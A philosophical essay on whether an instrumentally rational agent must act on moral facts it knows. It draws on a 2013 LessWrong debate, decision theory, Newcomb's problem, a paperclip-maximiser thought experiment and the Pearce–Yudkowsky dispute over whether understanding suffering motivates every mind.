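# Does instrumental rationality require acting on moral facts once they are known?

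## The question and where it comes from

An agent is instrumentally rational to the extent that it tends to bring about the situations it values, whatever those are. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such an agent must act differently when it learns a truth about right and wrong. Suppose a woman poisons her business partner in order to own the whole firm. She has the facts right. She knows how much her partner will suffer, has correctly estimated her chance of escaping the police, and knows for certain that murder is wrong. She is calm and in control of herself, and she follows the plan she has worked out as the surest way to get the firm. Most people would say that she acts very badly. The puzzle is whether she also acts irrationally, and if so, in what sense.

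Two traditions give opposite answers. David Hume held that reason discovers what is true and which means lead to which ends, while the ends come from the passions. On this view, a person can knowingly pursue a wicked end without making any error of reason. Immanuel Kant held that moral requirements are requirements of reason itself and bind every rational agent, whatever that agent wants.

Much of decision theory follows Hume, at least in its structure. According to Pacuit, in *Rationality (Lecture 7)*, its strict division between beliefs and desires comes from Hume. The two may be entangled, but they play very different roles in rational agency. Whether desires can be rationally criticized is still disputed. Michael Smith argued that they can in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he returned to the question of what could make a desire for something for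 its own sake open to reasoned criticism. He now thinks his old answer was wrong and looks for a better one in the metaphysics of agency, that is, in what it is to be an agent.

The puzzle presupposes moral realism, which in its weakest form is the view that moral statements are true or false and that some of them are true. A moral fact is a truth of this kind, such as that murder is wrong. This form is slightly too weak for the puzzle, because someone who thinks that "wrong" means "forbidden by local custom" can also count many moral statements as true, and few people would call a visitor irrational merely for ignoring local custom. The puzzle therefore also requires that moral facts hold whatever anyone believes or commands, and that an agent can come to know them. These are large assumptions, but a person who rejects both can still ask what would follow from them.

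Granting that there are moral facts does not remove the difficulty. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, accepts that realism is "cheap", since standard metaphysics already yields normative properties, but adds that this is less than many realists wanted. On this view, the underlying problem concerns action and has little to do with truth or reference. The poisoner, for example, has true moral beliefs and her moral words refer to the right things, but none of this has yet counted against her plan in her own deliberation.

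A final value is something an agent values for its own sake and not as a means. The poisoner wants the poison only for what it will do, but she may want to own the firm for its own sake. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude, as rain counts in favour of taking an umbrella. Normative reasons differ from motives. Her partner's half of the shares explains why the woman reached for the poison, but it may not count in favour of using it.

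### The exchange of 2013

The question came up in an unusually simple form in early 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in response to *Decision Theory FAQ*, a primer on rational choice by lukeprog and crazy88. To explain one principle, crazy88 borrowed a textbook example in which Jane must order at an unfamiliar restaurant without knowing how good the chef is. A good chef would make the monkfish delicious and a bad one would make it terrible, but any chef can make an edible hamburger. Whether the chef is good or bad, Jane is better off with the hamburger than with no main course, so ordering nothing cannot be the rational choice. The example includes only outcomes for Jane, not for the cow. The philosopher David Pearce objected in the comments that choosing the hamburger would still be irrational, because Jane would be discounting the cow's much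 stronger preference not to be harmed.

A commenter called Larks replied that the forum used "rationality" to mean either getting what you want or believing true things. Neither sense specifies what you should want. Larks allowed that caring about cows might well be good, but said it was different from being rational.

Another commenter, pragmatist, thought that this begged the question against moral realism. If harming cows really is bad, then epistemic rationality, the kind that concerns belief, requires us to believe that it is. Pragmatist admitted that "you should believe that harming cows is wrong" and "you should not choose to harm cows" are different claims, but found it plausible to infer the second from the first: someone who correctly believes that an action is bad should not do it, other things being equal. Epistemic rationality would therefore bear on what we should want.

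Larks conceded that rationality requires us to believe the moral facts if there are any, but pointed out that it does not follow that there are any, or that they concern cows. Someone else in the discussion thought that even this understated the point, and compared the case to creationism. People call creationists irrational because the evidence for evolution is so strong, and if the evidence for some moral truth were equally strong, they could say the same of anyone who refused to believe it. That seems right, but the creationist's failing is one of belief, which the poisoner does not share because she already believes what the evidence supports.

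The sharpest reply came from a participant who granted pragmatist both realism and moral knowledge, then asked what they implied for conduct. This commenter distinguished two kinds of rationality. One of them, epistemic rationality, or e-rationality, means forming and revising beliefs so that they fit the world. On this view, an agent who learns that murder is wrong has improved her beliefs, but e-rationality does not require her to act on that fact, just as it does not require her to put her beliefs in alphabetical order or learn the same fact in as many languages as possible. The commenter applied this even to norms about belief. A purely e-rational agent who learned of such a norm would follow it only as far as she expected it to make her beliefs more accurate.

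Instrumental rationality, or i-rationality, gave the same result. An agent is i-rational if it tends to bring about the situations it values. Unless its values already include something like following the instructions found in moral facts, it can disregard those instructions without inconsistency, even while knowing for certain that they are correct. The commenter did think i-rationality helps people choose lesser desires that serve their greater ones, and desires that they can satisfy together. But that advice depends on a person's other values, and pragmatist needed advice that would hold whatever those values were.

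The disagreement depends on what "should" means. If harming cows is wrong, then in the moral sense one should not harm them, and a realist can hardly deny it. Read this way, pragmatist's principle is close to a truism, but it does not show that Jane is irrational. To conclude that, pragmatist needed the further premise that anyone who knowingly does what she morally should not do is irrational, which is the claim in dispute.

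The commenter considered only two concepts of rationality in the reply and found the requirement in neither. Some other respectable concept might still contain it, such as one that requires coherence among all of a person's attitudes, or one that requires a correct response to reasons. The commenter seems to have seen this, and finished by asking pragmatist in what non-trivial sense it is irrational to learn a moral fact and refuse to follow it, and why anyone should care about being rational in that sense.

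The primer already contained such a concept. To distinguish rational decisions from right ones, crazy88 quoted the decision theorist Martin Peterson's definition that a decision is rational if the agent chooses what she has most reason to do at the time. Shortly afterwards, the primer describes rational decisions as those we make on the basis of our preferences and incomplete information. The two accounts agree if all reasons for action come from preferences. But if the wrongness of murder is itself a reason, and outweighs whatever the firm is worth, the poisoner's decision can be rational on the second account but not on the first.

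### Three questions that run together

People who argue about cases like hers often slide between three questions.

- Does knowing that an act is wrong move a person, at least a little, not to do it?
- Does the wrongness of an act give a person a normative reason not to do it?
- Is it irrational to know that an act is wrong and do it anyway?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose that moral knowledge always moves people a little. The poisoner then feels a pang as she measures out the dose, but ignores it because she wants the firm more. The pang does not show that she was irrational to ignore it, since people often override weak inclinations, usually for good cause. Suppose instead that she feels nothing. She might still have a reason to stop, just as a man who does not care about his health arguably still has a reason to see a doctor about the lump in his neck.

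What a person has reason to do can also differ from what it is rational for them to do, most clearly when they lack information. The primer retells Peterson's example of the Swedish king who in 1700 led 8,000 troops against a Russian army about ten times as large. A blizzard blinded the Russians and the Swedes won. Peterson calls the decision to attack right because it turned out well, but irrational because the Swedes had no good reason to expect that it would. Conversely, a traveller who waits at platform two because she has not heard that her train now leaves from platform four has good reason to move, but is not irrational to stay.

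The poisoner knows that the murder is wrong, so ignorance does not excuse her. If there is a reason against the murder and she knows of it, the remaining dispute is whether rationality consists, at least in part, in giving known reasons their due weight. Defenders of the Kantian answer say that it does. Defenders of the Humean answer can deny this, or they can deny that the wrongness was a reason for her at all. An argument that defeats one of these replies may not defeat the other.

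### The chain from fact to action

It helps to lay out everything that would have to happen for a moral fact to change what the poisoner does:

1. The murder is wrong.
2. She knows that it is wrong.
3. She judges that she ought not to do it, all things considered.
4. She intends not to do it.
5. She refrains.

At each step, we can ask whether rationality requires her to go on to the next, or whether she does so only because of something she already values. Given sufficient evidence, epistemic rationality covers the first step well enough. An agent with perfect habits of belief may never have come across the relevant fact, but here we suppose that she has. The last step can fail for reasons that have little to do with morality. People forget their resolutions, freeze, or give in to temptation in everyday matters such as diets and tax returns as much as in moral ones.

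The step from the second line to the third is easy to miss. "Morally wrong" is a judgment by moral standards alone, whereas "I ought not to do it, all things considered" is a conclusion that a person reaches after weighing morality together with self-interest, loyalty and anything else that bears on the choice. Someone can know exactly what a standard requires without treating it as decisive. For example, an editor may know that a sentence breaks the house style and still conclude that she ought to print it. Pragmatist's phrase "other things being equal" leaves the same gap, since other things are not equal for the poisoner, who stands to gain a firm.

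Many moral realists answer the comparison with house style by saying that morality has an authority style guides lack, and that its requirements always outweigh the rest. If so, it follows from the second line that she ought not to do it, but she must still come to judge so. One could go further and say that nobody really knows an act to be wrong until she judges that she ought not to do it. The third line would then follow automatically from the second, but it would be much harder to show that a flawless reasoner who has all the evidence must arrive at the second line at all.

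The gap matters because it allows for two different poisoners. The first thinks that the poisoning is morally wrong, but she doesn't live by morality and concludes that on balance she ought to go ahead. The second concludes that on balance she ought not to do it, and pours the poison anyway. Because the second acts against her own conclusion, we can argue that she is irrational without settling how morality relates to reason. The first acts on her conclusion, so to show that she is irrational, we have to show that a rational person who knew the moral fact would have reached a different one.

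### The triviality test

If we define a rational agent as one that has true beliefs, pursues its ends effectively and obeys any moral fact it knows, then both women are irrational. But calling them irrational in this sense only repeats that they knowingly did wrong. A definition of this kind can make any conduct irrational. If rationality includes making as many paperclips as possible, then everyone who spends an afternoon in the garden is irrational. This is why the 2013 commenter asked for a non-trivial sense of the word.

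A definition of moral facts can beg the question just as a definition of rationality can. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, suggested reserving "moral realism" for belief in facts that compel every possible mind once it knows them. Under that definition, an agent who knows a moral fact and ignores it is impossible, and anyone who thinks such an agent is conceivable must conclude that there are no moral facts. Neither result helps much with the example of the poisoner, in which we assume only that murder is wrong and that she knows it.

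The test also raises a problem for the Humean side. If "rational" means "effective at getting what one wants", then the poisoner is rational, but it does not follow that she ought to do what she wants. Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, found this kind of mistake in writing that rejects the whole idea of "shoulds" and then seems to advise readers to just do what they want. He observed that if there are no facts about what we should do, that advice is no more justified than advice to maximise total well-being or to open souvenir shops.

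To pass the test, an argument must start from a requirement that people have grounds to accept without appealing to morality, such as a ban on contradictory beliefs or a demand to take the necessary means to one's ends. It must then show that an agent who knows a moral fact and ignores it breaks that requirement. Instrumental rationality is the natural starting point because the poisoner already accepts it, having relied on it when she chose the poison.

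## What instrumental rationality asks of an agent that learns a moral fact

The 2013 commenter called an agent i-rational if it "tends to" get what it values. Without the words "tends to", anyone who got what he wanted would be rational, including the Swedish king whom a blizzard saved. A single victory proves little under this definition, because i-rationality depends on how a king who decides in that way would fare over many battles, most of them in clear weather.

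A tendency depends on circumstances, though, and an agent can keep failing without choosing badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic more than anything else and adds tonic to petrol, believing it is gin. If a malicious flatmate refills every bottle she buys with petrol, she will tend to bring about situations she hates, even though each time she does what makes sense given her beliefs. Resources matter too. A billionaire brings about more of what he values than a prisoner does, but we do not usually think this makes him more rational.

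The obvious repair is to compare the agent only with others who have the same information and options. But then we are judging whether the agent chooses well given what it believes and can do, rather than just counting successes, and philosophers have more direct accounts of choosing well.

### Coherence and expected utility

On one account, instrumental rationality is coherence between ends and means. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example that if you decide to give up smoking, it is rational to stop buying cigarettes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states the failure more exactly. A person is instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. This wording excludes cases that are not irrational. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth knows that she will have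 to cause pain, but she need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out either way. A new doctoral student knows that she will one day have to submit final paperwork, but she need not intend to do so yet if she trusts herself to form the intention when the time comes.

The philosopher John Broome gives an example of instrumental irrationality. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily as the fire approaches. He has no false beliefs, so the fault must lie in how his intentions fit with what he knows. The woman with the petrol does not have this fault, because her intentions are coherent with what she knows.

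The coherence rule runs into trouble when beliefs fall short of certainty. Suppose I believe that I will arrive on time only if I steal my neighbour's car, which I refuse to do, but I also think there is a very small chance that I could make it by bicycle. Arguably I can set off on the bicycle, still intending to arrive on time, without being irrational. Yet the rule convicts me. Decision theorists avoid this problem by working with degrees of belief. On their account, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

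EU(a) = Σ P(s|a) · U(a,s)

Here *a* is an act and *s* is a state of the world that could affect its outcome. P(s|a) is the probability the agent assigns to *s* if it performs *a*, U(a,s) is the utility of the resulting outcome, and Σ adds up the products for all the states. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma imagines deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. The year would be worth 200 to her if it is and 20 if it is not, while staying in her home town is worth 100 either way. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so she should go. Her choice is still rational if, by bad luck, a storm wrecks the boat in the first week.

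### Newcomb's problem

An agent that maximises expected utility and has accurate probabilities tends to get what it values, but in a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb it might not. A player faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* discusses a version in which the predictions are 90% reliable.

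If we treat P(s|a) as an ordinary conditional probability, the player should take one box:

- Opaque box only: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

This is evidential decision theory, which counts an act as evidence about the state of the world. Causal decision theorists object that the player's choice can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, so they assign the same probability to finding the million whichever act the player chooses. Whatever that probability is, taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

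In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave much richer, and they like to ask those who take both, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The philosopher James Joyce answers through two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra thousand, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel says she isn't rich because the psychologist who made the prediction knew what type of person she is. The most she could have got was $1,000, so she was right to take it. She admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but says this is a wish for Irene's options, not approval of her choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes this passage in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* and rejects it. He thinks that "rational agents should WIN", and that people shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone if all they envy is that person's choice.

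The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that comparing winnings is relevant only if everyone faces the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing causal decision theory can order from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed evidential decision theory must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that is no evidence for their theory. Yudkowsky would say that Newcomb's predictor differs from this host because it responds only to what people will choose, not to what theory they hold or how they reason. That difference is real, but Rachel and Irene still face different choices, since by the time Rachel chooses, her opaque box is almost certainly empty and Irene's is almost certainly full.

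David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, took Rachel's side but thought that neither side could refute the other. He held that he and others who take both boxes are not rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". But he conceded that his opponents can consistently deny this. On their view, a choice is rational if the agent can expect to do best given that she makes it. Once a reliable predictor credibly announces a large enough reward for a choice, that choice becomes rational. So on their view nobody can knowingly face a predictor who richly rewards irrationality.

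In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe proposes a connection between rationality and wealth that someone who takes both boxes could accept. She suggests judging people by the wealth their choices create, not the wealth they end up with. Over many rounds, she will find an average of $101,000 in the two boxes and take all of it, while her friend Erica will find an average of $901,000 and leave $1,000 behind each time.

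But in another game, this standard favors the choice that earns less. Envelope Y always holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if the predictor, again 90% reliable, expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Taking Y earns $20 but passes up an average of $90 in X, a net loss of $70. Taking X earns an average of $10 and passes up $20, a net loss of $10. By this standard, Chloe must therefore take X, although people who take Y end up with twice as much on average.

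So the commenter's definition is ambiguous in cases like these. Irene tends to get what she values if we count what agents end up with, but Rachel does better if we count what they make of their opportunities. This is a dispute about means, though, since everyone wants money. Yudkowsky says that winning need not be selfish, and that an agent whose utility function has a term for other people should win their happiness.

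Schwarz makes a related point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He describes a prisoner, Twinky, who will serve less time if she confesses, whatever her clone in the next cell does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. If she cares only about her own sentence, causal decision theorists say that she should confess. If she cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, they say that she should stay silent. Their theory does not settle whether she should care about her clone's sentence.

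### A hundred paperclips or sixty

Suppose an agent values only paperclips, so the utility of an outcome is the number of clips in it. Act A would yield 100 clips but kill someone, while act B would yield 60 clips and harm nobody. The agent is certain of all this and chooses A. It then learns that killing is wrong. This doesn't change how many clips either act would yield, so the agent still chooses A.

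The formula can include the moral fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the description of an outcome can include anything that matters morally, for example that the agent lied to bring it about. We can therefore describe the outcome of A as "100 clips and a wrongful killing". Its utility is still 100, because this agent assigns no positive or negative value to anything but clips.

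The agent also would not give up any clips to learn the moral fact. The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning it minus the expected utility of deciding now. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, but here its value is zero. Suppose the agent initially thinks it equally likely that killing is wrong and that it is not. It would choose A and get 100 clips whichever answer it learned, so the expected result of asking is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 clips, the same as without asking.

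Other information can change the agent's choice. Suppose it learns, along with the moral fact, that if it tries A there is a 50% chance that someone will stop it, leaving it with no clips. The expected utility of A falls to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent chooses B. It does so because of the risk of being stopped, though an observer might think the moral fact had moved it. If that risk fell below 40%, A would again be worth more than B's 60, and the agent would go back to killing.

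The agent would also give up clips for a warning of this kind. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that guards are on duty, and that guards would stop A half the time. Without asking, its best option is A, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 clips. If it asks first, it can choose A when there are no guards and B when there are, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 clips, so the answer is worth one clip. A moral fact could be valuable in the same way if it helped the agent predict how people would react, but an opinion poll would serve just as well, because people resist what they believe to be wrong.

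We get the same result if we define instrumental rationality as coherence. The agent intends to get as many clips as it can, believes that it must intend A to do so, and intends A. Learning that killing is wrong changes neither the end nor the belief about means. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality gives a similar human example, a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. His intention to press the button coheres with his other attitudes, whatever we think he ought to do. An agent that chooses A in such cases also meets the commenter's own definition, because it tends to bring about what it values.

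If the agent did switch to B even though the numbers of clips had not changed, that would not show that the formula required it to. Thoma explains that many decision theorists treat utilities as just a convenient way to represent an agent's preferences. They could say that the agent had cared about wrongdoing all along, or that its preferences had changed. They could also have represented its preferences if it had stuck with A.

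Some decision theorists do put limits on what an agent may care about. Most accept that rational preferences are transitive, so it is irrational to prefer *b* to *a*, *c* to *b* and *a* to *c*. But someone with these preferences could say that getting *a* when the alternative was *b* is a different outcome from getting *a* when the alternative was *c*. If this defense always worked, transitivity would rule out nothing. Broome therefore proposed that rationality sometimes requires us to be indifferent between outcomes, so that a person cannot defend such preferences by drawing distinctions that it would be irrational to care about.

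Broome's requirement does not help a moral realist show that the paperclip agent is irrational, because it stops people from caring about differences that do not deserve it. The agent fails to care whether an outcome involves a killing, which does deserve it. To show that this is irrational, we would need a requirement to prefer the outcome without a killing when the number of clips is equal, and even that would not be enough to outweigh the 40 extra clips in A.

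Wedgwood would change the theory more radically. He argues that rational choices maximise a certain kind of expected goodness, not expected utility. On his view, the paperclip agent should choose B if a killing makes an outcome bad enough in the relevant sense. But this is an alternative to the purely instrumental view, and defenders of the instrumental view will ask why a rational agent must pursue goodness that it does not value. Still, the example does not show that the agent is rational in every respect. As Thoma notes, people who think that some ends are irrational in themselves will regard expected utility theory as at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality.

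### Norms about belief

On the commenter's view, a purely e-rational agent follows norms, even norms about belief, only for the sake of accuracy. Suppose she learns that it is wrong to think ill of a friend on slight evidence. If such evidence makes it somewhat more likely that her friend stole money, she will ignore the norm and become somewhat more confident that the friend did.

This notion of epistemic rationality can explain more than it may seem to. In epistemic decision theory, which Thoma also describes, agents receive high epistemic utility for being certain of truths and low utility for being certain of falsehoods. Philosophers have used this idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and that people should revise them in a particular way when they get new evidence. Rules that seem to be independent norms may therefore be good ways of being accurate.

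But if accuracy is simply a goal, an agent should sometimes be willing to adopt a false belief in order to gain many true ones. Imagine an archive that will admit a historian only if she first comes to believe, against all the evidence, that its founder was a saint. Adopting that one false belief would give her access to thousands of true ones. Most of us would still call her belief about the founder epistemically irrational, however much she learned in the archive.

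Consistency raises another difficulty. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a person who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Concern for accuracy partly explains what is wrong here, since at least one of these beliefs must be false. But someone might hold a thousand well-supported beliefs and also believe that at least one of them is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true either, yet giving up any of them might make her beliefs less accurate overall. If she is still irrational, epistemic rationality involves more than accuracy.

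I think these cases show that the commenter's notion of epistemic rationality is too weak, or at least not the only reasonable one. But a stronger notion does not help pragmatist much. Suppose epistemic rationality also requires people to follow their evidence and be consistent. An agent who knows that killing is wrong and that act A is a killing must then believe that A is wrong, and may not tell herself that it is permissible. She can meet all these requirements and still choose A, because they concern only what she believes.

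### Learning a truth that could not have been false

The paperclip example has a technical difficulty. Decision theorists commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Learning a proposition then means ruling out the worlds in which it is false and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, which is called conditionalisation. When I learn that it is raining, for example, I rule out the worlds in which it is dry.

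Some moral facts fit this model. "What she did last night was wrong" is false in worlds where the poisoner put sugar in her partner's tea. But many philosophers think that the most basic moral truths are necessary. If it is wrong to kill people for the sake of paperclips, then it is wrong in every possible world, whatever happens there. Call this truth N. The set of worlds where N is true contains every world, so the laws of probability give it a probability of 1 before the agent has learned anything. For any proposition X, it follows that

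P(X|N) = P(X and N) / P(N) = P(X) / 1 = P(X)

There are no worlds to rule out, and no probability changes. In the standard model, nobody can learn a necessary truth.

This result gives little support to a Humean, who might point out that the paperclip agent is certain of every basic moral truth from the start and still kills. The agent is certain only because "Killing for paperclips is wrong" and "2 + 2 = 4" are true in exactly the same worlds, so the model treats them as a single proposition. Anyone certain that 2 + 2 = 4 is therefore also certain of every basic moral truth. The result also casts doubt on the earlier calculation, because in this model even a saint would assign no value to learning that killing is wrong, since she would already be certain of it. We therefore need a better model to tell whether the paperclip agent's indifference comes from its values.

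One repair is to deny that basic moral truths are necessary. Conditionalisation then works as usual, but two worlds could be exactly alike in everything people do and suffer and still differ in whether killing is wrong, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

Another option is to say that the agent really learns a contingent fact about language, namely that the sentence "killing is wrong" expresses a truth. This is plausible for someone learning English, but less so for a slave owner who comes to see that slavery is wrong, since he already knew what the words meant.

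The most flexible repair is to add impossible scenarios that the agent has not ruled out, much as a mathematician may be unsure whether a large number is prime. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty do something similar when they assign probabilities to rival moral theories, even though the false ones may be necessarily false. Schwarz points out a danger of this approach when he criticizes a decision theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that requires agents to suppose mathematical falsehoods. If an agent is certain of some elementary truths but not of everything that follows from them, its degrees of belief violate the classical laws of probability.

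Whether this matters for moral facts depends on what kind of truths they are. If "killing is permissible" contradicts nothing in logic or mathematics, an agent can be unsure about it without breaking those laws. But if moral truths follow from principles of pure reason, as a Kantian may hold, being unsure about them would break those laws.

We can rerun the paperclip example with the extra scenarios, assigning half of the probability to those in which killing is wrong and half to those in which it is not. In all of them, A yields 100 clips and B yields 60. When the agent learns that killing is wrong, it rules out half of the scenarios, so this time it does learn something. It still ranks A above B, and it still would have given up nothing to learn this fact. An agent whose utility function penalized wrongdoing enough would have given up something to learn it, and might have chosen B.

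## Whether understanding a moral fact moves every mind

The paperclip agent learned that killing is wrong and went on killing. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could learn this without gaining some motive to stop. Motivational internalism is the view that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong necessarily has some motive not to do it, however weak. If a man says that murder is wrong but has no motive to avoid committing it, internalists conclude that he is insincere or doesn't understand his own words. Externalists think the motive comes from something else, such as affection for others or a wish to do right, which a person could lack. The two camps argue about the amoralist, a real or imagined person who knows right from wrong and does not care.

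Even if internalism is true, the poisoner can still kill her partner, because she can feel a weak motive not to and override it. But if internalism is true of every possible mind, no agent can know that killing is wrong and be wholly indifferent to it, so the Humeans lose their clearest example.

### Pearce's argument from felt suffering

David Pearce, whose objection about the cow started the 2013 exchange, went further than most internalists. HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014) collects his comments, which contain roughly this argument:

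1. Agony is bad, by its very nature, for whoever is in it. A woman in unbearable pain can't sensibly wonder whether it is bad for her.
2. To understand agony fully, you have to know what it is like, and to know that you have to feel it. Predicting how a creature in agony will behave is not enough, just as a complete theory of echolocation would not tell you what it is like to be a bat.
3. Nobody can feel agony and be indifferent to it, because being disturbing is part of the experience.
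4. So anyone who fully understood another creature's agony would want to stop it.
5. An agent that doesn't care about the suffering it causes therefore lacks knowledge.

Pearce grants that psychopaths often predict other people's behaviour very well and know that their victims suffer. But he thinks they misunderstand the world, because they cannot represent another person's experience as though it were their own. He contrasts them with mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see somebody else touched. He argues that someone who shared all feelings in this way could not wantonly hurt others, because hurting them would be like hurting himself.

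If the argument works, we can criticise the paperclip agent without a new concept of rationality. Its indifference would come from ignorance, so it would fail the ordinary requirement to know the world as it is. Pearce also argues separately that a rational agent would weigh everyone's preferences impartially.

The step from 3 to 4 is doubtful. If I feel an exact copy of the cow's terror, I want *my* terror to end. I could end it by sparing the cow or by leaving the slaughterhouse. Batson and colleagues (1981), in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, tested something close to this. Forty-four women watched another woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and then had the chance to take her place. Some believed that if they refused they would have to watch all the remaining shocks, and others that they could soon leave. Among women who believed that Elaine was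 unlike them, 64% offered to take her place when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did so when they could leave. Among those who believed that she shared their values and interests, 82% offered when they would have to keep watching and 91% when they could leave. Each group had only eleven women, and the experiment did not give anyone a copy of Elaine's pain. Still, the results fit the suspicion that distress at another person's suffering can move people to get away from it, and that helping also takes concern for that person.

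Pearce could reply that a woman who leaves no longer fully understands what Elaine is going through. But his opponent will then ask why she must keep understanding it. Epistemic rationality forbids her to believe that the shocks have stopped, but it does not obviously require her to prolong a painful experience just to keep her understanding complete.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky denied step 2. He argued that a paperclip maximiser that had to persuade Jane of something would work out exactly what she feels, how strongly she wants to be happy and why happiness seems so mysteriously compelling to her. It could predict everything she would say on the subject, including any papers she might write on the puzzle of consciousness. He uses "knowledge" to mean what narrows down the possible states of the universe. By that measure the maximiser has nothing left to learn about Jane, although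 it has never been happy and has no sympathy for her. He compared this with his own understanding of a villain in his fiction. He knows exactly why the character wants to kill people, and could write eloquently about the urge in the character's voice without feeling it himself.

Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view is tempting. He thinks that when happiness seems desirable in itself to someone, she is mistaking a fact about her own motivation for a feature of happiness. If she then pictures another mind that fully understands happiness, she includes her own motivation in the picture, so she can't imagine that mind being unmoved.

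He allowed that one could define "knowledge" so that knowing a feeling includes having it and acting on it. But by that definition, he said, Pearce does not know what it is like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser, since Pearce is not making paperclips. People who neglect paperclips would then be as ignorant as an agent that neglects pain.

Pearce replied to this parallel that we could probably make paperclips seem supremely valuable to a human, by conditioning him or putting electrodes in his brain's reward centres. But if we then cut the connections between his pleasure centres and his thoughts about paperclips, the value would vanish, and he would realise that it had never been in the paperclips. Agony is different, Pearce argued, because it needs no object to make it bad. He concluded, with some hesitation, that pleasure and pain are the only measure of value, and asked how anything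 could matter without them.

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser does not find paperclips rewarding, so it has no illusion to lose. It ranks actions by how many paperclips they lead to, then performs the highest-ranked one. Perhaps nothing would matter to an agent without feelings, but it would still choose actions this way. Pearce's story about the fetishist explains how a human might get over paperclips, and does not apply to an agent that never depended on pleasure.

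### Can a feeling come apart from its motive?

Pearce and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a feeling can be separated from its role in motivation and whether full knowledge of a feeling requires having it. Pearce's argument works only if he is right on both points.

In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), David Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain just as we do but has no wish at all to be rid of it. His pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach and turns his mind to mathematics. When it is intense, he crosses his legs and snaps his fingers. Some philosophers would say that a state with these effects isn't pain, and they would find Pearce's third step easier to accept.

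Real brains also provide evidence. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, studied rats after destroying nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive them to seek rewards. Such rats will starve next to a pile of food. Yet when the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips much as healthy rats do. They seemed to like the sugar without wanting it. The reverse also seems to happen, as in addicts who increasingly crave a drug while enjoying it less.

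Pearce raised this kind of evidence himself. He asked how heroin could produce bliss without desire if the desirability of happiness were only the mind's picture of its own motivation. Yudkowsky was less sure here, but suggested that the memory of the bliss creates a desire for more heroin later, and that a mind incapable of any desire might also be incapable of happiness.

The evidence is awkward for Yudkowsky's explanation and at least as awkward for Pearce. If a person can be in perfect bliss and want nothing, then a feeling can be as good as feelings get without moving anyone to act. Pearce would have to say that agony differs from bliss in this respect, and it may. The evidence from rats concerns only sweetness, and we have to infer what the rats felt from their faces.

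Pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by certain brain injuries, offers a closer test. People with it can tell that a pinprick is painful and say how strong the pain is, but they don't pull away, and some smile. Pearce can fairly reply that these patients feel pain without agony, because they no longer find it unpleasant. But if by "unpleasant" he means partly that the sufferer wants the pain to stop, then step 3 is true by definition. The argument then depends on whether someone must have this want themselves to know about it in others.

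### Does knowing a feeling require having it?

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Many philosophers conclude that some facts about experience cannot be conveyed by physical theory. Others think Mary gains only an ability, such as imagining red or recognising it at a glance. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser that has never suffered lacks a skill without being wrong about anything.

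Suppose instead that Mary does learn a new fact. By analogy, the paperclip maximiser does not know what agony is like. But our puzzle concerns an agent that knows a moral fact, such as that it is wrong to burn people for fun, and knowing this is different from knowing what agony is like. A few people are born unable to feel pain, yet they can know that it is wrong to burn people and care about it a great deal. If they can know this without ever having felt a burn, an agent may know it without what Pearce calls full understanding. His argument would then show only that the amoralist lacks something other than moral knowledge.

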